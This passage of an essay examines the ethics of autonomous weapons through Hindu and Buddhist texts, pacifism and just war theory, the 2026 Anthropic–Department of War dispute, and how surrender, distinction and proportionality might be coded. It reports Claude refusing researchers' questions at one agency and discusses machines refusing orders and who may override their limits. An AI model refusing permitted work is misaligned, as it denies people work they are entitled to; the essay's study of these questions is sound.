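Just before the battle, the Pandava archer Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army and loses the will to fight. The *Bhagavad Gita*, a 700-verse section of the *Mahabharata*, is his conversation with Krishna, his charioteer.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Bhagavad Gītā* identifies three arguments that Arjuna makes against fighting: victory would bring no joy if it meant the deaths of his family, killing his cousins would make him no better than they are, and war leads to lawlessness, which would endanger women and children. The article links these to consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, though Arjuna doesn't separate them so neatly.

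Krishna accuses Arjuna of cowardice and tells him that fighting is a warrior's duty, and that he will reach heaven if he dies and rule the earth if he wins. He also says that the self is eternal, so nobody really kills or dies. If that were the whole answer, it would also excuse killing prisoners. Yet elsewhere the epic clearly presents a night-time massacre of sleeping warriors as an atrocity.

Krishna's main answer is that Arjuna should do his duty without attachment to its fruits, or results. Refusing to fight is also a choice, so it wouldn't free Arjuna from responsibility. He also can't control the war's outcome, which depends on thousands of other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares acting without attachment to learning an instrument. A beginner who judged each day's practice by how it sounded would soon give up, while one devoted to the music would keep practising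 and improve.

Sreejith Sugunan argues in an essay for the ICRC that this teaching is also about how to fight. Right after promising Arjuna heaven or earth, Krishna tells him to treat gain and loss, victory and defeat, as the same before he joins the battle, because only then will he avoid causing harm. Sugunan takes this to mean that a warrior without self-control has no place in a righteous war. But he accepts that the Gita itself sets no limits on weapons or methods. A calm warrior would still need the epic's other rules to know whom he may attack.

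### Whether a machine can act without attachment

A robot seems to meet Krishna's standard easily, since it feels no anger, has no hope of glory and doesn't mind losing. Krishna tells Arjuna to "simply be the instrument" of deaths that he, as God, has already decided on. Arkin could make his case for robots in these terms.

How well a machine fits the ideal depends partly on its design. An act-consequentialist weapon would choose every action for its fruits, which Krishna tells Arjuna not to do. A weapon that followed fixed rules would come closer, but even its calm would not be an achievement. Krishna describes desire as an enemy that Arjuna must defeat within himself, and a machine has no desire or anger to overcome.

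The machine also lacks a role. Krishna says it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well, which is a problem for the argument that robots should replace soldiers because they would do the job better. Balkaran and Dorn suggest that the warrior class could today mean a state's uniformed personnel, but this would not obviously include their equipment. A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that Arjuna's bow had no dharma either and that only the person using a weapon needs one. That is reasonable, but Arjuna chose each man he shot at, and the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose each target.

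Nothing in the Gita suggests that a manufactured object has an eternal self or accumulates karma. If the machine has no karma, the karma of its killings would presumably fall on the people who sent it. Even a righteous war brings such karma. At the end of the *Mahabharata*, the heroes spend time in hell because of their violence before they enjoy heaven.

That ending reflects the non-violent strand of dharma, which persists throughout the epics. In the *Ramayana*, the other great Sanskrit epic, Sita warns her husband Rama that handling weapons can lead to wicked thoughts. Her warning would apply to the owners of a robot army even if the robots could not think. Mohandas Gandhi drew a different lesson from non-violence. Sugunan explains that Gandhi thought violence was part of the natural order, so people should stay in the middle of it and use restraint to reduce the harm. Sending an autonomous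 weapon removes the commander from the position in which Gandhi thought people should exercise that restraint.

### The Buddhist precept against killing

Buddhism grew out of the same culture, but the Buddha rejected the idea that warriors who die in battle go to heaven. When a professional soldier asked him about it, he at first refused to answer. The man persisted, and the Buddha told him that such a warrior is reborn in hell or as an animal, because he dies wishing for the deaths of others.

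This story appears in Harvey, Crosby and colleagues, *Reducing Suffering During Conflict*, a background paper for a 2019 Red Cross conference in Sri Lanka. The paper explains that the first Buddhist precept is to abstain from destroying living beings, including animals and insects. Precepts are training rules that people take on voluntarily, not divine commands. A person breaks this one by killing intentionally or by telling someone else to kill, so it also applies to commanders at every level who order killing.

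Buddhaghosa, a fifth-century commentator, listed five elements of an act of killing: a living being, the perception that it is alive, the will to kill it, an attack, and a resulting death. The will to kill matters most. The Buddha said that karma *is* intention, so someone who accidentally steps on an insect does not suffer for it, though recklessness counts as a bad intention. Hatred and greed make a killing worse. A wish to protect others has good effects, but according to Harvey and colleagues these don't cancel the bad effects of the killing.

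A machine has no will to kill in this sense, but its user does. Buddhaghosa's list of ways to kill includes traps. Under the monastic code, a monk who digs a pit to kill whoever falls in commits one of the gravest offences if a person dies in it, even though he never knew who the victim would be. By analogy, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon against people is responsible for the deaths it causes. Designers might share the blame. The fourth-century monk Vasubandhu held that when an army kills, all its soldiers are guilty, because they share a goal and encourage one another.

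In Buddhist ethics, calm also counts for less than Arkin might hope. Harvey and colleagues say that a sniper or drone controller who kills calmly and without compunction is in a state of "wrong concentration". They add that these operators also need to be mindful of whom they must not kill, which is to their credit. A machine could be very good at avoiding the wrong targets, but its lack of anger would not make it good to kill legitimate ones.

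### Killing out of compassion

Some texts of Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that spread through East Asia and Tibet, allow killing in exceptional cases. In a well-known story from the *Skill in Means Sutra*, the Buddha in a past life is a ship's captain who learns that a robber on board plans to murder 500 merchants. If he warns the merchants, they will kill the robber in anger and suffer for it. The captain, who is willing to go to hell for it, kills the robber himself to save the merchants and to spare the robber the karma of 500 murders.

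An autonomous weapon could hardly act as the captain did. He knew exactly whom he was killing and what the man was about to do, and he cared what happened to him. Unlike a machine, a commander can feel compassion and accept rebirth in hell for someone else, but it is difficult to see how he could act for an enemy's sake without knowing which enemy the weapon will find.

Other versions of the exception are looser. According to the *Arya-satyaka-parivarta*, an early Mahayana text, a ruler who has tried to avoid war and fights only to protect his people may escape the usual karma of killing. The Chinese monk Zhenhua, while a soldier, called killing one man to save a hundred "expedient mercy". This is close to a consequentialist calculation, and nations can abuse it. From the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, many Japanese monks supported their country's wars, arguing that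 saving Japan meant saving true Buddhism.

The early texts offer little support for such exceptions. In one story, a monk urges an executioner to kill his victims with a single blow instead of torturing them. The Buddha expels the monk because he had still recommended killing.

### A strict reading and a protective one

On a strict reading of the first precept, the machine would not fight, though it could still make threats. The Cambodian monk Maha Ghosananda told a story about a dragon king who gave up killing and was then attacked by children. A wise being told him he could still hiss and show his fire. But enemies who learned that the machine never killed anyone might ignore its threats.

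As with the Sermon on the Mount, the duty would fall on the people who might build or launch the machine. Buddhist engineers would have a particular problem, because the Buddha named the weapons trade, but not soldiering, as a wrong way to earn a living.

The Red Cross project on Buddhism and the laws of war takes a more permissive view. The ICRC's *Buddhist Guidance and Support for Armed Forces*, a practical guide based on the project's research, states that the Buddha "neither condoned nor condemned war". It points out that he didn't tell rulers to disband their armies and says he accepted that defensive wars might sometimes be necessary.

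The first part of this reading has some support. The Buddha never directly criticised his follower King Pasenadi for fighting defensive wars. But he also said that victory breeds enmity, and what he told the soldier about hell is hard to describe as neutral. Harvey and colleagues, writing for the same project, say intentional killing can never be a good action but may sometimes be a necessary evil. They also quote the scholar Rupert Gethin, who thinks the absolute standard is the normal one in early Buddhism and the more flexible one comes mostly from later texts. The guide aims to persuade soldiers to fight with restraint, and telling them first to resign would not help them do that.

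The guide's rules of engagement are stricter than the law. It says soldiers should attack only combatants and military objects that pose an immediate threat, and should capture or disable enemies instead of killing them whenever feasible. They should not hesitate to use lethal force when necessary to protect comrades or civilians, and they should refuse illegal orders. The guide does not discuss autonomous weapons, but Arkin's point about expendable robots applies to its preference for capture.

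Other parts of the guide apply only to people. It tells soldiers to ask how they can become combatants who can act rightly, and recommends meditation. It also makes them responsible for stopping abuses by their comrades. Replacing a unit with machines would remove the people who might intervene.

### Soka Gakkai's call for a ban

Soka Gakkai International (SGI) is a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan. Its statement *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (23 July 2026) calls for a treaty with a complete ban on systems designed to select and attack human targets. SGI bases this on the dignity of life, which it describes as the heart of its Buddhism, and says that people must never delegate decisions with grave consequences for human life to AI.

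Much of the statement resembles what the Vatican and secular campaigners say, including its warning that these weapons reduce people to data. Its most distinctive argument is about remorse. Daisaku Ikeda, the movement's long-time president, said in 2014 that robotic weapons kill with no possibility of "pangs of conscience or remorse". He later asked whether anyone would still hold back from an attack after recognising an enemy as a fellow human, and whether people would still feel the regret that helps former enemies make peace.

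Shany and Shereshevsky, too, want to protect restraint. But Ikeda's point about regret would matter even if the machine attacked only the right people. A commander can regret deaths that a machine caused, but he may never learn much about them. In Buddhist terms this is a loss for him too, since Harvey and colleagues say people who don't recognise and regret their wrongs are likely to suffer more for them.

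SGI also answers the claim that more precise weapons would spare civilians by asking whether states would accept an enemy using such weapons on their people. Most would not, but they wouldn't accept enemy artillery either, so the question is a better argument against war than against autonomy.

### The four cases

In Case A, both traditions would have the machine hold its fire. In the *Ramayana*, the demon king's brother comes to Rama's camp asking for refuge, and Rama's allies suspect a trick. Rama takes him in, saying that a good man protects an enemy who asks for refuge even at the cost of his own life. The *Mahabharata* is relevant to the faked surrender last week. Drona's son Ashvatthaman massacres the sleeping warriors and justifies it by listing the other side's breaches, including the trick that killed his father. In the epic, those breaches do not excuse the massacre. Harvey and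 colleagues likewise say that one violation does not justify another.

Case B is harder. Protecting the town is plainly a warrior's duty, but Krishna's advice not to act for the sake of results gives no way to compare three deaths with three or four. Rama tells his brother not to use a weapon that would destroy all the demons for the guilt of one, which is some reason to wait and spare the neighbours.

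A machine following the strict Buddhist reading would never strike the mortar crew, and neither would one following Christian pacifism. On the protective reading, it may strike because the crew is an immediate threat, which leaves the question of when. In one Buddhist story, the god Sakka is fleeing an enemy army when his chariot begins to knock birds' nests out of the trees. He turns his army around to save the birds, risking defeat, but the enemy assumes he is attacking and runs away. The story favours waiting, but Sakka risked his own army, whereas a machine that waited would risk the people in the town.

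The *Laws of Manu* protects the bathing soldier in Case C much more clearly than the laws of war do, because it forbids killing someone who is unarmed or naked, and he is unarmed and probably naked. Balkaran and Dorn ask whether such rules exist to keep the fight fair or out of compassion for the vulnerable. If they exist to preserve a warrior's honour in a fair fight, a machine has no honour to lose, but its commander does. If they exist out of compassion, they protect the bather whoever or whatever is attacking him. Both Buddhist readings also rule out killing him, because he poses no immediate threat.

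In Case D, the duty of a role conflicts with the requirement that a war be righteous. Bhishma, the revered great-uncle of both sets of cousins, thinks the Kauravas are in the wrong but leads their army because of an old oath. The epic honours him for his loyalty. A machine modelled on him would protect the invaders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead reads the Gita as holding that people who fight for an unjust cause can't fight justly. On that reading, the machine should refuse.

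Buddhists would reject the invasion on either reading. The emperor Ashoka, whom many Buddhists regard as a model ruler, gave up wars of conquest after his invasion of Kalinga killed 100,000 people. But someone has to recognise that the war is an invasion. A Buddhist officer in the British Army, quoted by Harvey and colleagues, says that soldiers must judge their government's motives before a battle, because they must not hesitate once it starts. Anyone launching an autonomous weapon must make the same judgement beforehand.

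A rule against striking first would not be enough. SGI's statement retells a Buddhist parable in which an age of constant killing ends because a few people promise not to harm anyone who does not harm them. The machine in Case D fires only on people who attack the invading army, so it could follow that rule exactly while helping to conquer the defenders' country.

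## Whether a machine that kept to its principles would fight at all

In Case A, nearly every framework has the machine hold its fire, but in Case D the frameworks lead to different answers. The laws of war give the machine no grounds to refuse the invaders' order, while Kant's universal law test, Vitoria's rule about unjust wars and Shaltut's reading of the Quran all give it grounds to refuse. A machine built on Christian pacifism or on the strict reading of the Buddhist precept against killing would refuse too, but only because it would refuse to fight in any war.

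American law distinguishes among these refusals when soldiers make them. It exempts people from combat if their conscience forbids them to fight in any war, but not if they object only to a particular war, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), a Vietnam War case. It requires soldiers to disobey clearly illegal orders, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked sailors, an example in the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*.

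A machine could have any one of these limits without the others. If it had no other rules and its commander ordered it to fire in each of the four cases, it would respond as follows:

| What the machine refuses | A: surrender | B: civilians near a target | C: the bathing soldier | D: the unjust war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All war | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Unjust wars | Fires if its side's cause is just | Fires if its side's cause is just | Fires if its side's cause is just | Holds fire |
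| Clearly unlawful orders | Holds fire | Fires | Fires | Fires |

A machine that judged only the cause of a war would shoot a man with his hands up as long as the cause was good, so it would need rules of conduct as well.

### Pacifism without religion

Absolute pacifists hold that killing people in war is always wrong. Contingent pacifists accept that a war could be right in principle but think that all or nearly all real wars are wrong. Bertrand Russell went to prison in 1918 over his opposition to the First World War, yet he supported the war against Hitler. The American philosopher Robert Holmes argued in *On War and Morality* (1989) that modern war inevitably kills innocent people and that nobody has given an adequate justification for killing them.

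An absolute pacifist's rule is the same in every war, so an engineer could program it without knowing anything about the war. A contingent pacifist's rule depends on facts, and autonomous weapons might change some of them. The objection that modern war kills innocent people has little force against a weapon that attacks only uncrewed boats far out at sea. But greater accuracy doesn't answer the objection that governments nearly always misjudge their reasons for going to war.

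### Tonkens's pacifist robots

Ryan Tonkens, who has argued that Kantians may not build Kantian machines, concludes in a 2013 paper that people should either program autonomous robots to be pacifists or not build them. He thinks that people have a duty to be pacifists, and that because a robot's builders choose its values, they violate this duty if they program it to kill. Tonkens accepts that lethal robots might obey the laws of war and even make war less inhumane in some ways, but he doesn't think this makes up for the harm that modern wars do.

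In *Armed military robots*, the editorial that introduced the paper, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) explain that Tonkens argues against lethal robots even if some wars are justified, because he finds contradictions in the project of building them. Even the four editors, who had founded a group to campaign for arms control of military robots, expected many writers in the field to find his view challenging.

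Tonkens's conclusion has some support even without the premise that everyone ought to be a pacifist, which most people reject. The most widely accepted justification for killing is self-defence. A soldier under fire may shoot back to save himself, but a robot has no life to defend, so its shooting back could be justified only as defence of other people.

The best reply to Tonkens is that defending other people often justifies force. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1965 that if people have a right not to be attacked, someone must be allowed to use the force needed to stop an attack, because otherwise it would hardly be a right. If a passer-by with a rifle in Case B may shoot the mortar crew to save the town, it is hard to see why she may not build a machine to do it. A pacifist could answer that a right doesn't justify every means of protecting it, since a shopkeeper's right to his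 goods doesn't let anyone shoot a shoplifter. Tonkens could add that the passer-by can see this crew and this town, while an engineer decides years in advance, for wars she knows nothing about. That is a good reason to limit when the machine may fire, but not to forbid it from ever firing.

Critics of pacifism also say that a pacifist army invites attack. This is less of a problem for Tonkens than for most pacifists, because his conclusion is only about robots, and a state whose robots never killed anyone could keep its human soldiers. The objection becomes serious if the enemy has lethal robots that human soldiers can't beat, because the state would then have to send people to fight machines, and many of those people would die.

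Arandjelović predicts that lethal robots will lead to fewer and less deadly wars. If he were right, a contingent pacifist might have to support the robots, though an absolute pacifist would not.

### Whether both sides have an equal right to fight

A machine that refused only unjust wars would need a rule for how a war's injustice affects the soldiers who fight in it. Walzer thinks it doesn't affect their right to fight. He blames leaders for starting an unjust war, not the soldiers, who mostly fight because their government conscripted them or they believe what it told them. Once they take up arms, soldiers on the two sides threaten each other, so all of them become legitimate targets and all may shoot back. The invading soldiers in Case D may therefore defend themselves, and presumably may use a machine to do it.

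Jeff McMahan, an American philosopher, rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that people don't lose their right to life just by being dangerous. A police officer who aims at a gunman to stop him killing people is a threat to the gunman, but if the gunman kills the officer, he commits another murder. The defenders in Case D are like the officer, so the invaders have no right to kill them, even in self-defence.

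Leveringhaus describes two traditions of thinking about who may kill. In one, the answer depends mainly on the intentions of the person who kills. In the other, it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, for example by being responsible for an unjust threat. McMahan belongs to the second. On his view, the machine in Case D must not fire because the defenders are innocent, and its lack of intentions doesn't matter.

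Civilian deaths also become harder to justify. The law weighs them against the attacker's military advantage, but McMahan thinks an advantage in an unjust war usually isn't a good that could outweigh anyone's death.

McMahan accepts that many soldiers on the unjust side are young, misinformed or afraid of prison. He thinks this may excuse their killing but doesn't make it permissible. Walzer's view is appealing in large part because it's unfair to expect a frightened conscript to judge his own government. A machine has no family and can't go to prison, so it isn't unfair to make it refuse. Walzer's defenders could reply that the right to fight belongs to the soldiers the machine protects, as it would if they were firing rifles.

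But even on McMahan's view, soldiers on the unjust side may sometimes fight. If the defending army attacks civilians, it acts wrongly, and the invaders may stop it. So if the town in Case B belonged to the invading state, that state's machine could strike the mortar crew. A machine that shut down whenever its side's cause was unjust would leave those civilians unprotected.

Seth Lazar raised a difficult objection to McMahan in 2010 about how much responsibility for an unjust war makes someone liable to attack. If the threshold is high, many conscripts and army cooks on the invading side aren't liable, and the defenders could kill so few of their enemies that they would be close to pacifism. If the threshold is low, civilians who voted for the war or paid for it might be liable too. McMahan replies that most civilians contribute far too little to justify killing them. Still, a machine applying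 his theory to individuals would have to estimate each person's share of the blame, which no sensor can measure.

McMahan doesn't want the present laws of war to give the two sides different rights, because each side would claim to be the just one. A government that programmed his theory into its weapons would do the same, and the machines might then treat every enemy soldier as a wrongdoer, even one who is taking a bath and threatens no one. A safer design would let the machine refuse to fight for a cause it judged unjust, but would never let it attack more people because it judged the cause just.

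### What the machine would need to know

Most just war theorists think that at most one side in a war can have a just cause, and sometimes neither does. On that view, if the machines on both sides of a war trusted their own governments, the machines on at least one side would be wrong.

To judge whether its side's war is just, a machine would need to know things like who attacked first, whether its government tried to avoid the war, and what the government plans to do if it wins. The answers can change, as when an army that has driven out an invader decides to keep some of the invader's land. Much of this information is secret, and the machine would get most of what it knew from the government it was supposed to judge. The enemy could also plant false evidence that the machine's own side was the aggressor, and if the machine believed it, it would stop fighting.

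An outside institution could judge the war instead, and McMahan has suggested an international court. The United Nations already makes some such judgments, but Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The General Assembly condemned the invasion a few days later by 141 votes to 5. A machine programmed to obey the Assembly would have stopped fighting for Russia, so a government planning an invasion wouldn't buy one. Other governments might worry that a hostile majority could switch off their defences.

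A simpler limit would confine the machine to its own country's recognised territory. It would then refuse to help the invaders in Case D without judging anyone's motives. But it would also refuse to defend an ally, and it would be little use where the two sides were fighting over the border. The enemy might also use false satellite signals to mislead it about its location.

Zárdai (2023) points out in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* that the people developing these weapons are not trying to build machines that choose sides. He argues that a machine without capacities like ours can't make moral judgments as people do, so nobody should let it kill on its own. If engineers gave it those capacities, it would be cruel to create it just to send it to war. A machine that could judge the justice of a war as well as a thoughtful soldier might well have those capacities.

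A less capable machine could still refuse to fight, but the refusal would be its designers'. Riesen writes on the Blog of the APA that near-future robots will inherit their goals from us and will not be able to choose their own principles. A robot that stopped at the border would be following a decision someone made at the factory, and its owner could try to reverse that decision.

### Who can switch the limits off

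According to Zárdai, one reason armies might want machines is that they don't disobey orders. A state is unlikely to buy a weapon that may refuse to fire in battle. But if the commander can switch off the weapon's moral limits, those limits restrain him only as long as he wants them to.

States might accept a machine that refused only manifestly unlawful orders, since they already expect this of soldiers. In October 1956, Israeli border police received orders to shoot Arab villagers who broke a curfew, including people coming home from work who hadn't heard about the curfew. In the village of Kafr Qasim, they killed nearly fifty people. Officers in other villages had the same orders but let people go home. The court that convicted several of the men said a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it as a warning.

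A programmer could list some orders of this kind, such as orders to kill prisoners or shipwrecked sailors. The order at Kafr Qasim would be harder to catch, because enforcing a curfew can be lawful. The officers who held their fire understood that people who had been at work all day couldn't have known about the curfew. A machine that could recognize this would still fight for the invaders in Case D, where the order to fire breaks no rule of conduct.

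Mistakes would also be common among the machine's refusals if unlawful orders were rare. Suppose one order in 1,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the machine refuses nine in ten of these but also refuses one lawful order in 100. It would make about eleven mistaken refusals for every correct one. (The real rates would have to come from tests, such as simulated combat.) A commander who could override refusals would usually be right to do so, and might eventually stop reading the machine's reasons.

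One compromise is to lock the machine's limits and log every override, much as Arkin's design does. The log works best against a commander whose superiors want him to obey the law. If his superiors ordered the crime, the log may not matter until they lose power.

The state could give a copy of the log, or one of the keys needed for an override, to someone outside the army, such as a judge, a parliamentary committee or the weapon's manufacturer. Whoever held it could prevent a crime, but could also delay a lawful attack. In Case B, a twenty-minute delay would lead to three or four deaths in the town.

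### When the maker refuses

A company can also refuse to supply its technology for autonomous weapons. In 2026 one such refusal led to a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department's terms of use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

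Anthropic's refusal to power fully autonomous weapons was not pacifist. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He refused because he thought current AI systems weren't reliable enough to power them and the necessary guardrails didn't exist. He also said that the Department had not accepted an offer to work together on improving reliability.

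Anthropic did not claim a right to judge wars either. Amodei wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. In Case D, a ban like Anthropic's would keep Claude from firing weapons itself, but it wouldn't stop human officers in the invading army from using Claude to plan their attacks.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never have "any veto power" over the Department. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He said he might also use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

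The word "veto" exaggerates what Anthropic could do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, and could not alter Claude or shut it down once the Department had installed it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic had offered at a December 2025 meeting to consider exceptions if officials called the company in real time. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the restrictions themselves. Still, an exception that depends on a phone call gives the manufacturer a share in the decision, and a commander watching shells fall on a town would have reason to object.

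Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, but accepted that the Department could choose any supplier it liked. On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the Department's supply chain. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), but held that its motives didn't matter under the law at issue.

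The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges thought the Department could reasonably fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California court, that agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security work. The dissenting judge thought the law covered only malicious suppliers. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government opposes this.

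The majority's reasoning could apply to any military AI that sometimes refuses orders, even if it refuses only unlawful ones. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can get them labelled a risk, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

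On the other side, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that an army can't depend on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a good reason not to buy from such a supplier, especially for systems that soldiers will rely on in battle, but a much weaker reason to punish a company that stated its limits before the sale.

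One company's refusal also can't keep AI out of an army that has other suppliers. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Refusal would have more effect if engineers at several companies joined in. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case, as did a group of Catholic moral theologians, but the employees spoke only for themselves.

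## What the rules would require of a machine

A machine can refuse an unlawful order or spare a surrendering man only if engineers have turned the relevant rule into software. They start from a principle, such as the ban on attacking anyone who has surrendered, choose signs of surrender that a sensor can detect, and write code for what the machine does when it detects them. Arkin's simulated tests of his ethical governor left out the sensing step.

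### Surrender

The 1977 Protocol protects a fighter who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article that defends autonomous weapons, argues that this wording makes the engineers' job easier than critics think. The fighter must make his intention clear, so the machine doesn't have to guess it. A camera or microphone can pick up the usual signals, such as raised hands, a shouted offer, a pilot waggling his wings or a ship's crew lowering its flag. According to the article, machines can recognise such patterns reliably, and some existing systems already do.

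Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) objects that these weapons can't understand the subtle clues to what people intend. A man standing in the open with his hands up is giving a clear signal, but other cases are harder. The law accepts surrender in any suitable fashion, which no list of gestures can fully cover. A man with a broken arm can't raise both hands, and a man pinned down in a trench may wave his shirt. Code based on a list would protect fewer people than the law does, unless it also made the machine hold fire whenever a fighter stopped fighting and did something the machine didn't recognise.

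For Case A, the code might follow these steps:

1. If the man's hands are visible and empty and he isn't running away, hold fire.
2. Keep the weapon trained on him and tell him over a loudspeaker to move away from the rifle.
3. If he reaches for a weapon, treat him as a fighter again.
4. If the camera loses sight of his hands, hold fire and move to get a better view.

Under these steps, a faked surrender last week doesn't affect how the machine treats a man surrendering today. A man who keeps shooting under a white flag has no protection, but the machine has to judge that from his own actions. After a week in which half the raised hands were tricks, software that learned from experience might treat raised hands as weak evidence of surrender. It might then shoot men who were really surrendering because of what their comrades did. Engineers would have to stop the part of the software that judges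 surrender from learning.

Step 4 gives the man the benefit of the doubt, which the law doesn't clearly require. The Protocol's presumption in cases of doubt covers civilians, not fighters who may be surrendering. But the Protocol does protect anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an army can't excuse itself just by saying that its machine didn't detect this.

The 2025 article adds that courts judge attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can see wounds and hear screams, and a pilot flying over it can't, so the infantryman has to meet a higher standard. Applied to machines, this rule could reward an army for buying cheap cameras, because a weapon that detects less would have to meet a lower standard. According to the article, a weapon's limitations restrict where a commander may send it, but that solves the problem only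 if the commander knows what they are.

However good the cameras are, the machine will sometimes shoot men who are surrendering and sometimes spare men who are not. Engineers can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. Suppose a machine meets 1,000 enemy fighters, 100 of whom are trying to surrender:

| Setting | Surrendering men it shoots | Other fighters it spares by mistake |
|---|---|---|
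| Strict: misses 10% of surrenders and wrongly sees one in 2% of other fighters | 10 | 18 |
| Cautious: misses 1% of surrenders and wrongly sees one in 20% of other fighters | 1 | 180 |

The cautious setting saves nine surrendering men and leaves 162 more fighters free to keep fighting. If one in twenty of those fighters went on to kill somebody, about eight people would die. A robot operating alone mostly risks only itself, so an army could easily accept the cautious setting. The choice is harder if infantry are standing next to the robot, as they may be in Case A.

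### Distinction

The 2025 article treats distinction in a war between regular armies as mostly a matter of recognising objects. Tanks look distinctive, soldiers wear uniforms, and the article says that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. The code would still need exceptions for military medics and chaplains, whom the law protects even though they may wear uniforms.

Fighters are harder to identify in civil wars because they may dress like everyone else, and in a failed state many civilians carry guns for their own safety. The presumption of civilian status is easy to program. The machine labels everyone a civilian and changes the label only when it has evidence that a person is taking a direct part in the fighting. The article suggests checking whether the person is armed and whether he is pointing the weapon at friendly troops or at people the law protects.

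That test would miss many people who are taking part, such as the article's examples of a lookout, a man who directs mortar fire by mobile phone, and someone burying a bomb by the road. It would also catch some people who aren't, such as a shopkeeper aiming a shotgun at a looter. A soldier who watched for a minute would probably understand what the shopkeeper was doing.

The machine's surroundings matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose its software correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. In a market with 990 civilians and ten fighters, it would target nine or ten fighters and about 50 civilians, so about five in six of its targets would be civilians. On a front line with 990 fighters and ten civilians, it would target about 940 fighters and probably no more than one civilian.

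A commander might therefore lawfully use the weapon on the front line but not in the market. This supports the article's main claim that distinction governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. The article gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, but also three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that the commander would have to use the drone.

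One objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near the target, whereas the drone aims at her. The article replies that only people can carry out attacks. The drone just executes a process, and the commander is attacking the command centre whichever weapon he uses.

The cleaner is better off with the drone than with the bomb. But the drone kills civilians only because it looks for weapons as well as uniforms, and uniforms alone are enough to identify every soldier. If the commander could switch off weapon detection, he would kill the same soldiers and hardly any civilians, so the legal duty to take precautions, on which the article relies, would require him to do so. The weapon's design therefore matters to distinction, because it determines which precautions a commander can take.

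The claim that a machine only executes a process is also hard to reconcile with the duty to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. If the commander's role ends at launch and the machine then searches for hours, nobody is left to carry out that duty.

### Proportionality

Proportionality is the hardest of the three rules to program, because it requires comparing unlike things. A computer can estimate how many civilians an attack will kill, but it has no unit for the military advantage of destroying a bridge, and no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths that advantage would justify. In the article's command centre example, the assumed limit for a proportionate attack is twenty civilian deaths, but it could equally have been ten or forty.

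In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) tried to use data to decide how much weight to give military advantage and proportionality. They gave an imaginary weapon two scores in each scenario: force protection, which stands for military advantage, and proportionality, which is higher when an attack is easier to justify. Force protection averaged 15 in the first scenario and 8 in the second, while proportionality averaged 4 and 10. They then used three formulas to weight the scores, based mainly on how much each score varied in a simulation, and ranked the scenarios by how suitable they were for the weapon.

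| Basis for the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Total, first scenario | Total, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in each score | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Gap between the simulation and an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Each score's information relative to the other's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

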